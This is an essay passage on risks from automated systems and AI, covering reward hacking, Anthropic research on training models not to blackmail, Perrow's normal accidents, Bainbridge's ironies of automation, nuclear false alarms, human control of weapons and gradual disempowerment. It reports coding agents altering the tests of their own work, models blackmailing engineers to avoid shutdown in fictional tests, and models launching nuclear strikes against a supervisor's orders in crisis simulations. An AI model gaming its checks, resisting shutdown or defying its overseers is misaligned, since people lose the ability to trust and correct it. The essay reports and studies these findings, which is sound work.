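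The failures seen in practice have been milder than those in the theorems. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a machine scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective, as the boat that circled for points did. Marklund and colleagues say that most known cases are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. They also point to recent reports of coding agents that changed the tests of their own work to get better scores. They argue that an agent running a power grid could cause a catastrophic blackout if it did the same to its safety simulations.

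### Can people train the right aims into a machine?

Wiener saw that people can't always write down what they want. For example, nobody has a set of rules that defines a good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, like a schoolteacher. Developers of language models now do something similar. People choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the model to give answers that the second network predicts people would prefer. This spares people from having to state the aim in full, but they can't be sure which aim the model has learned.

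Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier tests had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

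But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Like the number of operations in the hospital, the test score improves while the behaviour it was supposed to measure does not.

Other training carried over much better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on these matched the best results of direct training with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that a machine must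 be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw, since training the model to advise people on their dilemmas changed how it acted in its own.

The same examples can teach different aims. A parent who sees that a child has taken no biscuits can't tell from that alone whether the child is honest or afraid of being caught. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour, after each had read documents describing a different set of intended values, and the models ended up with different values. A person who saw only the shared examples could not have predicted which values each model would apply elsewhere.

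Training a model to behave well in one kind of situation can leave it behaving badly in others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released, on cases like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the model hardly ever resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models. The researchers had success with other kinds of training in fictional tests of older models. These results show that developers can do better than training on the test, but not that the improvement will hold in a situation unlike any they tried. This problem is hard to fix for the worst situations because, as Wiener noticed about nuclear war, nobody can collect the real examples that a machine would need to learn from.

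## Machines that fail, and the people who must catch the failure

The machines in Wiener's stories cause harm while working perfectly. People who run real machines tend to worry more about breakdowns, and there is a good case that they are right. Chemical plants, reactors and warning systems have failed many times, sometimes killing thousands of people. The fear of malfunction also depends on fewer premises than the fear of machines that work too well, because nobody disputes the harm from a stuck sensor, while philosophers can argue about whether sixty years of good service has harmed a town. And if a machine controls something irreversible, such as the launch of nuclear missiles, a single failure could be catastrophic.

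The natural reply is that engineers can prevent breakdowns with better parts, more backups and better training. If so, malfunction is a practical problem that should shrink over time, and anyone who fears it most has to show that such precautions have limits.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to show this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." His own summary of the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators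 made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have if somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong.

Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. He calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another. He calls it tightly coupled if it has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a committee can reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can usually understand what broke. The stuck sensor at the invented dam would be an ordinary component failure, which better maintenance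 could have prevented.

Perrow argues that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anybody understands them. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Testing can't rule them out, because a machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million sets of three.

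Safeguards also add parts that can fail. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need contradictory kinds of management. They need central command, because tight coupling requires immediate responses and only the people at the top see the whole system, but their complexity means that decisions should be left to the operators on the spot, because only they can make sense of small, odd failures. He concluded that society should abandon some dangerous systems, shrink them, or redesign them completely.

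His later examples fit the theory less well. By his own account, Bhopal and Chernobyl, some of the worst industrial disasters, were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Perrow also noticed that accidents rarely become catastrophes. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, where at least 4,000 people died, but each time another condition for catastrophe was missing, such as wind in the wrong direction or a crowd living nearby. This is some comfort about chemical plants, but not about nuclear missiles, because people have already aimed them at their targets.

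### Organisations that rarely fail

Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and power grid operators. They credited this record to leaders who valued safety as much as performance, junior staff who could act on their own within a shared culture, constant learning from near misses, and plenty of backups. They thought that accidents depend heavily on how people organise themselves, and that Perrow was therefore wrong to treat them as built into the technology.

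Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. They point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or divert planes. These cases therefore support Perrow's theory. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, which makes a system more complex. Engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify the design, and they can put lifeboats on a ship without predicting every way it might sink.

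Dulac and colleagues make the stronger argument, at least for systems that people are free to slow down or simplify. They admit that doing so reduces efficiency, which is why designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems. Some systems also have to react within minutes, whatever their owners would prefer, and the last safeguard in those is usually a person who watches the machine.

### Bainbridge: the person who has to step in

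In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the person who must catch a machine's failure may be able to do very little. She wrote mostly about industrial plants, where designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. As a result, operators are left with only the hard parts of the job.

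An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. Manual skills fade without use, though how quickly is a question for experiments. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore control the process like a beginner, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator may also not know what the process has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone taking over in an emergency can't do.

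Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

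Engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are good, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously".

Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people to do so. She also reports a worry that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, which later generations would not have. When the keepers of the invented dam retire, their successors likewise lack those skills.

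Her argument joins the two fears about machines, because a machine that works well can make its own rare failures worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dam's gate fails ten times a year and the keepers catch 99 failures in 100. The town then has one flood every ten years, and if each flood reaches 20 houses, the average is two houses a year. A better gate fails only once in ten years, but its keepers are out of practice and catch only half the failures, so there is a flood every twenty years. People have also trusted the gate enough to build on the flood plain, so each flood now reaches 200 houses. The average is now ten houses a year, five times as many as before, even though the gate fails a hundredth as often.

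This needn't happen. If the staff still caught nine failures in ten, the average would stay at two houses a year. It would be far lower if the council had also banned building on the flood plain. But the council would have to pay for the training and enforce the ban through decades when both seemed unnecessary.

### Three nuclear false alarms

The staff of nuclear warning systems have the job Bainbridge describes, with much higher stakes. On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack for tests had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. According to another of the Archive's publications, the screens showed 1,400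 missiles. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern was unmistakably that of an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board.

In one of these incidents, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and eventually told him 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before he planned to call Carter, the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980.

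The false missile warnings of June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June, according to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault ran the system in the same configuration and set off the alarm again.

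Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had worked because people had caught the machine's mistake, but they asked whether the same staff could have coped with a real attack that began during the confusion. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the failures were organisational, though officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes. He also argued that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been more tense.

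On 26 September 1983, when US-Soviet relations were very tense, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for American missiles. It reported one launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". As the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the radar operators had seen nothing, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He was suspicious because the alert had passed nearly thirty checks so cleanly. He rang headquarters, reported a malfunction, and waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50.

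The popular story that Petrov saved the world is probably exaggerated. The computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, several layers of officers would have assessed it, and Soviet plans probably called for waiting until warheads had exploded before launching. But Petrov could not know how the others would react. He thought it was lucky he was on duty, because he had a civilian education and his colleagues had learned to obey orders.

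### Why most alarms are false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that false alarms come on one day in 1,000 and real attacks on one day in 100,000, and that the system never misses an attack. Over 100,000 days there will be 100 false alarms and one real one, so the share of alarms that are false is

100 / (100 + 1) ≈ 99 per cent

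A machine that launched missiles whenever an alarm sounded would start a war by mistake within about three years on average. Its chance of getting through ten years without a false alarm would be under 3 per cent. Wiener's imagined missile machine would have this problem even if its programmers had given it the right objective.

These invented rates make the machine look more reliable than real warning systems have been. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American commanders held 147 conferences about signals that might have been threats to North America. The commanders also held four conferences of a more serious kind, which brought in senior officers, roughly one every 137 days. There was no attack during that period.

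The figures change a great deal when other information is available or an attack is more likely. The second row of the table shows the figures if a separate radar wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. The third shows them for a crisis in which attacks come on one day in 1,000.

| Situation, per 100,000 days | False alarms | Real attacks | Share of alarms that are false |
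|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, quiet times | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Alarm confirmed by radar, quiet times | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| One alarm, during a crisis | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The second row explains much of what people did right in 1980, when they checked the sensors. Their advantage didn't come simply from being human, since an officer who launched at every alarm would be as dangerous as the machine, and engineers could program a machine to wait for the radar. But a confirmed alarm would still be false one time in eleven, which is far too often for an automatic launch. The calculation also assumes that the radar fails independently of the first system. In 1979 the same simulated attack appeared at several command posts at once, so checking one screen against another would have seemed to confirm it.

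The third row happens to match Petrov's odds. In a crisis the machine is as accurate as before, but its false alarms are much more believable, and the people in charge have more reason to act on them quickly.

### Dennett: authority beyond competence

*What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that the real danger of AI is that people will overestimate how much their machines understand, "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence", rather than that superior machines will seize power. Dennett accepted that superhuman AI was possible in principle, but thought it much harder to build than its enthusiasts claimed.

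Any argument that still relies on machines being generally incompetent, including some of the above, is out of date. As of late 2026, AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Dennett's warning still applies because it concerns the gap between authority and competence, which can widen even as machines improve if people hand over authority faster. Competence in one field is also weak evidence of competence in another. A judgement about an enemy's intentions, unlike a mathematical proof, can't be checked line by line before anyone acts on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes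 suddenly, and in rare cases most of them took violent or nuclear action. In a later experiment with twelve newer models, nuclear strikes occurred even against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the risk. These results show why a high score in mathematics doesn't qualify a model to command missiles, but they don't show how today's models would behave, because the models tested are now old and the crises were fictional.

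Refusing authority to a competent machine also has drawbacks. Maden notes that computers now beat the best human diagnosticians at some tasks, and a hospital that overruled them out of caution would harm patients. To keep trust in proportion to ability, Dennett wanted people to ridicule fake human touches in software, advertisers to list its known shortcomings, and makers who conceal its gaps to go to jail. These remedies would help with gaps that somebody knows about, but they would have done little at Three Mile Island, where the designers had never imagined the combination of failures that occurred.

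### Keeping a person in charge

The usual answer in debates about weapons is "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require that people know enough about the weapon and the situation, have a real chance to use their judgement, and can limit the weapon's tasks and targets. This is a stricter standard than having somebody press a button. Petrov was part of the process, but he was instructed to rely on the computer, which discouraged him from using his own judgement.

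Tomašev and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI agents. They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. When agents pass a task along a chain, a small misunderstanding can spread all the way down because no single step looks wrong. The researchers want agents to stop and question an ambiguous request or ask a human to check it, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". They also want tighter rules for irreversible tasks.

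Making agents stop and ask a person helps if that person can answer the question. If agents ask too often, people will approve requests without reading them, and if they ask too rarely, people will be out of practice. Tomašev and colleagues say that organisations need to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes. Bainbridge's problem remains even with one agent, because the overseer may be checking decisions that the machine makes better. Simulators can give people practice, but not with faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge saw no use for a human in failures that unfold within seconds. A system that can fail that quickly needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes that nobody should build the system, and Perrow would have agreed.

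Governments have made some commitments, but most are vague. In September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed that autonomous weapons need human control and judgement. But it allowed people to exercise control indirectly, through measures taken before the weapon is used, so limits a programmer set months earlier might count. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the understanding covers only major strikes, and neither side has explained how it will work.

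The word "major" leaves out a lot. The American crews started their engines in June 1980 as a precaution, but Soviet officers could have read this as preparation for an attack. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". A September 2026 agreement between China and the United States deals with this problem more directly by providing for communication, which can't stop a false alarm but can give the other side a reason to wait. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents, and adds that their militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

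Neither country can easily check whether the other keeps a promise about human control. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. They know of no comparable test for AI. An inspector could count the officers in a command post, but would find it much harder to tell whether they had the time, information and permission to disagree with the computer.

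## Losing control by handing over decisions one at a time

An officer can overrule a computer only if somebody still understands the machine and the officer still has the authority to refuse. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a society that lost both long before anything broke. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons bring them food, music, literature, hot baths and the voices of their friends. One of them, Vashti, lectures on Australian music from her armchair and is content. Her son Kuno, who climbs an old ventilation shaft to see the hills, tells her that people built the Machine but "cannot make it do our will now".

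In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people lose control in small steps. The authorities abolish the respirators people need to breathe outdoors, and hardly anyone objects because few wanted to go out. The Machine's designers left full directions when they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and nobody understands the whole. A Central Committee announces the changes but does not really cause them, since it is yielding to "some invincible pressure" whose source nobody knows.

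The Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, begins to fail only after this. The music develops gasping noises and the bath water stinks. People complain at first, then get used to it. When the beds stop arriving, officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. Eventually the air and light fail, and the people underground die.

The breakdown kills them only because nobody is left who can repair the Machine or live without it. They would have been just as powerless if the Mending Apparatus had never failed. But the story is a poor example of purely voluntary surrender, because the authorities also kill babies who look too strong and punish rebels by exposing them to the outer air. More recent arguments describe how people could lose control in a similar way without coercion.

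### Enfeeblement, and decisions nobody can follow

Stuart Russell thinks Forster's story explores the problem of enfeeblement well. Rousse quotes Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Each generation has had to learn how to run civilisation from the one before, because books alone can't operate a power station. Once machines can operate it, a student has much less reason to spend years learning how. It is sensible for any one student to choose something more enjoyable, but if a whole generation does so, there may be nobody left to teach the next.

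Russell's remedy is a cultural change. He wants people to value "autonomy, agency, and ability", because a machine that gives people what they want won't keep them in control if they don't want to be. People do sometimes keep up skills they don't need. Chess, for example, is still popular although computers play it far better than anyone. But people enjoy chess, and they seem much less likely to keep up skills like sewage treatment for pleasure.

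People could keep all their skills and still lose their say in how they are governed. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, asks whether public decisions made by algorithms are legitimate, meaning whether the people they affect have good reason to accept their authority. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund allowed that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denied that this gives them the right to rule. Danaher applies the same reasoning to algorithms, arguing that people can't take a proper part in a decision if they can't follow how the system makes it, and that good results don't make up for this.

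Suppose a system correctly refuses a woman a disability benefit. She could have asked a clerk for the reasons and checked them for mistakes. But if nobody can understand how the system reached its decision, she has to take it on trust, and so does the judge who hears her appeal.

Danaher considers two solutions. Resistance means keeping algorithms out of some decisions, and accommodation means helping people keep up with the algorithms, perhaps by enhancing human abilities. He doubts that either will work without endangering other things we value in public decision-making. The office that brought in the benefits system may have had excellent reasons, such as fewer errors and shorter queues, and resistance would mean giving up those improvements.

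Most people couldn't follow a central bank's forecasts or a court's ruling on a patent, but they can reasonably accept them because independent experts can follow them and object in public. His standard therefore can't require every citizen to understand every decision. The threat is greatest where no independent person can check the machine's reasons, and much smaller where opposition parties, journalists and judges can.

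### Krook's guardian for the whole human race

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, removes bad decisions from the picture altogether. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do a wide range of human tasks, which is far more intelligent than people and acts in humanity's best interests. He makes four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward can adequately compensate them for losing it.
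2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand it more and more decisions, until deciding for oneself only leads to a worse life.
4. Institutions will come to prefer the machine's decisions and will resist human ones.

People would then have to choose between obeying the machine and accepting a worse life. Krook expects most of them to obey and gradually lose the ability to do anything else.

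He tests this against a case where delegation clearly helps. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. But suppose a car's makers program it to do everything it can to prevent harm, and its owner wants to go to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night. The car might refuse to go. She meant to hand over only the steering, but she has also lost the choice of where to go. In this way, delegating the means can turn into delegating the ends, though only if somebody gives the car a veto.

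Krook also compares life under AGI to a legal conservatorship, in which a judge takes away a person's right to run their own affairs and appoints a guardian to run them in that person's interests. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father gained control over her money, her work, and whether she could marry and have children, while she kept performing on world tours. Krook thinks her case shows how disempowering it is when someone else makes all your decisions, even in your own interest.

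The Spears case is weaker evidence than Krook suggests, because her supporters did not think the decisions were in her interest. They were angry about an allegation that she had to keep a contraceptive device against her will. Krook's argument requires a guardian who chooses well, so a closer comparison would be a woman whose parents pick a degree, job and husband that all suit her. Many people would still feel she had missed something, but they would probably be less sure of it than in Spears's case. A conservatorship also begins with a court order, so it fits Krook's fourth assumption better than his third, which is that people give up their decisions willingly.

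His other comparison is with American slaveholders, who defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His answer is a good reason to distrust appearances of contentment, but it doesn't show that someone who really is content and free to stop resembles a slave.

Krook's argument depends mainly on its first assumption, that nothing can compensate people for losing their autonomy. This fits badly with his description of the AGI as acting in people's best interests, because such a machine would then refuse to take their autonomy. Krook must therefore mean "interests" in a narrower sense, such as better finances, careers and love lives. Read this way, his argument is more plausible, because a machine could serve some of people's interests so well that they lost a more important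 one. It also no longer needs the claim that no reward could make up for lost autonomy, and people who join an army or a monastery seem to think that some rewards can.

### When the machine changes what people want

Krook's AGI takes over the choices people make. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI can also change the wishes behind those choices. Much AI safety research aims to build "intent-aligned" systems, which do what people intend. Mitelut and colleagues think such systems can reduce human agency without disobeying anyone or seeking power.

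Mitelut and colleagues argue that a machine's recommendations can influence people's intentions. A system that tries to satisfy those intentions as fully as possible can give people what they want, or get them to want things that are easier to provide. A person with a few predictable wants is easier to satisfy than someone who keeps changing her mind. The researchers also argue that evolution has given people no protection against this, partly because people can feel in control of their choices when they aren't.

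A calculation with invented figures shows how a small influence can add up. Suppose a man likes cooking and takeaways equally, and gives each a value of 10. Whatever he does in the evening, he likes 1 per cent more afterwards, and he likes the other 1 per cent less. His assistant tosses a coin on the first evening and then always recommends what he currently prefers. If he follows its advice for 100 evenings and the coin favoured takeaways, the values become

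takeaways: 10 × 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 27.0

cooking: 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7

He now prefers takeaways by more than seven to one because of a coin toss, even though every recommendation after the first matched what he wanted that evening. If he had alternated between the two, both values would still be about 9.95. Boredom gives real people some protection, and they also form habits without an assistant.

Mitelut and colleagues ran simulations in which simple artificial learners, standing in for people, received recommendations from a truthful assistant that never forced them to do anything. When the assistant could affect what the learners valued, their goals changed drastically, even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulations show that this can happen in a simple model, but they don't show that it is common among people.

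They propose making the preservation of people's long-term agency a separate goal, and penalising a system for reducing it even when users are satisfied. They think AI systems, not people, must increasingly judge whether an action preserves agency, because people can't predict the effects well enough, though they accept that no computer could work this out for everybody. This would give the machines that might be reducing people's freedom one of the most important decisions, how much freedom people have left.

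### Economies, cultures and states that no longer need people

A person who never uses an AI assistant could still lose influence if employers and governments stopped needing people like her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to nearly everyone. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
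2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system speeds up the losses in the others.
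6. People could end up permanently unable to affect their own future, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The second step is easy to overlook, because no large society has ever run without human labour. Butler thought machines would treat people well because they would need people to feed and mend them. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens when machines no longer need people.

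Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers earn less and their wishes have less effect on what companies produce. A manager who keeps human staff out of loyalty may lose business to one who doesn't.

Culture has also depended on people, since a song, belief or custom could spread only if people passed it on. One that quickly killed everybody who adopted it would usually die out. If AI systems write, select and respond to much of what circulates, ideas can spread with less human participation, and this protection against harmful ideas weakens.

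Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives even a harsh ruler some reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police would have less to fear from its citizens. Some oil-rich states already tax their people lightly and consult them little. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government's independence from its taxpayers doesn't have to end democracy.

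These losses of control could reinforce one another. Companies that earn money without workers can spend some of it lobbying against taxes and regulation. A government that depends on those companies for revenue is likely to listen. People who have lost income have less to spend on opposing the companies or the government, and AI-produced media may persuade them that the arrangement is natural.

People can lose control to machines without anyone choosing that outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 employers, and each gains 5 by replacing its staff with AI. Each replacement also slightly weakens human influence over the economy, which causes every employer a loss of 0.01. An employer that considers only its own position gains 5 and loses 0.01, so it goes ahead. If all of them do this, each gains 5 but loses 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, leaving it worse off by 5. If the loss per replacement were 0.004, each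 would lose only 4 in total and be better off by 1. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that whether individually sensible choices lead to a bad result depends on the size of the shared loss.

History suggests that being needed doesn't guarantee people good treatment and isn't always necessary for it. Slaveholders needed their slaves' labour and treated them terribly, while pensioners in rich countries do little paid work and often live well. Kulveit and colleagues have a reasonable answer to both cases. Slaves couldn't withhold their labour without risking violence, so the need for it gave them little power. Pensioners have votes, savings, and younger relatives who expect to grow old themselves, so they rely on people who still have influence. In Kulveit and colleagues' worst case, no one has that influence any more. Owning shares in AI companies wouldn't fully protect people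 either, because shareholders rely on courts and governments to enforce their claims.

The answer makes the argument harder to establish, because the loss has to reach almost everyone in all three systems before these protections disappear. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would organise against such a process while it was still under way.

### Many small harms that end in collapse

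In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also describes a gradual route to catastrophe, but in her account the early steps are already harmful. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligent machine suddenly taking over, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a healthier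 society might have survived the same attack.

Researchers who study present harms such as surveillance and those who study extinction often treat their concerns as separate, and Kasirzadeh wants to bring them together. Reducing present harms also reduces existential risk if those harms can accumulate into a permanent catastrophe. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. This supports the claim that a collapse could be worldwide, but doesn't show that survivors could never rebuild. The same connections also helped researchers share data and develop vaccines quickly during the pandemic.

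*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes both accounts as gradual loss of control. It defines the category as Kasirzadeh does, as disruptions that build up to a critical event, and illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces workers until they can't afford to live. Combining the accounts hides a practical difference. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that watch for accumulating disruptions, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system. This network might miss the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because production could rise and services improve while people's influence declined.

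The four standards make the difference clearer.

| Case | Parts | Instructions | Users' intentions | People's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster's Machine before its defects | meets | meets | meets | open to dispute |
| Krook's benevolent AGI | meets | meets | meets | fails if autonomy counts |
| Assistant that narrows its user's wants | meets | meets | meets, partly by changing them | open to dispute |
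| AI in the economy of Kulveit and colleagues | meets | meets | meets, for each operator | fails |
| Kasirzadeh's collapse | mixed | mixed | mixed | fails |

Nothing malfunctions in the first four cases. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system pursues the goal its own operator gave it. Kasirzadeh's example, by contrast, involves malfunctions and crimes from the beginning.

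### Is handing over a decision a loss of agency?

A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate is exercising her agency. She has chosen whom to trust, and if the operation succeeds, she can do things she couldn't do before, such as walk. Someone who insisted on making every decision herself would achieve very little. It therefore seems wrong to say that people lose agency whenever they hand a decision to a machine, or to measure the loss by counting the decisions they hand over.

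This objection is right about the surgeon. Agency includes setting aims, making choices that take effect and revising them, and the patient can still do all three. She decides she wants to walk, the surgeon's skill helps her do it, and she can ask for a second opinion. The same is true of many uses of AI, including most of those Krook worries about. For example, a person who lets an app choose the music can turn it off.

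The argument that delegation destroys agency succeeds when delegating takes away abilities such as setting one's own aims or revising the arrangement. If an assistant has shaped what its user wants, the user's agreement is weaker evidence that she still sets her own aims. People who can no longer change an arrangement have lost the ability to revise it, however freely they entered it, though whether they could regain that ability is partly a question of fact. The argument is also strong when people delegate under pressure, as when a company must automate or go bankrupt, and when the loss falls on people who never agreed to the arrangement.

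One person's freedom to change her mind can also depend on what others do. While half the town still drives, a woman who has switched to a driverless car can easily go back. If everyone else switches, driving schools close and insurers may stop covering human drivers. Her neighbours have then removed an option she was relying on, without meaning to. The surgeon's patient can leave because there are other surgeons, so her example can mislead when applied to a whole society.

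Agreeing to each step is also different from agreeing to the combined result. A farmer with twenty fields who sells one a year to pay his bills has no farm after twenty years. He is largely responsible for that, because he could count his fields and stop selling. A society that delegates its decisions one at a time may have nobody keeping count, and may be unable to stop even if somebody is. If its citizens could see the whole arrangement, debate it, vote for it and later vote to end it, they would be using their agency much as the patient does.

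A vote to hand over power permanently would be harder to defend than a reversible one. John Stuart Mill argued that people's freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justifies respecting their choice. Other irreversible choices, such as having a child, leave most later decisions open. Permanently handing government to machines would close off far more, and it would bind people who weren't yet born at the time of the vote.

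## The view that the real danger lies with people and institutions

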